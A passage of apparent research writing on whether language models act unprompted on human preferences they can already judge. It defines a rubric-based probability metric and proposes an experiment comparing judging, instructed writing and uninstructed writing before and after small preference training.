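Δ measures how closely a model's writing without the rubric matches its writing with the rubric. If Δ is zero, the model already writes as it would with the rubric. If Δ is −0.1, each token is typically about 10% less probable without the rubric. During training, Δ rose and fell closely with the quality scores of the three leading models (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). However, it only covers preferences that someone can write down.

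A fuller experiment would measure three things in the same model, for many different preferences:

- Judging: how often it picks the answer that people prefer from two of its own.
- Writing when told: how good people find its answers when the prompt describes what they want.
- Writing when not told: how good they find its answers when the prompt leaves that out.

Measuring how well a model writes with clear instructions is necessary to rule out a lack of skill. Many people can recognise a good eulogy but can't write one, and a model that writes badly even with clear instructions may have the same problem. If it writes well only with such instructions, it has both the knowledge and the skill but doesn't use them unprompted.

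The researchers would then train the model on about a hundred comparisons concerning one preference and repeat the measurements in new situations, including some with tools. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a way to build such training sets. It takes pairs of answers from six existing datasets and has a language model estimate, for each of 66 values, whether a judge guided by that value alone would prefer one answer, the other or neither. Developers can then train on one value at a time and see what else changes.

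If feedback mainly selects what pretraining supplied, this small amount of training should be enough for preferences that the model already judged well, and the improvement should carry over to the new situations. If knowing what people prefer is largely separate from acting on it, good judgement beforehand wouldn't predict how much training the model needs, and the model would improve mainly in situations similar to the examples. People who know the situation, such as the families in the case of eulogies, would have to rate the answers, because another language model could share the tested model's blind spots.
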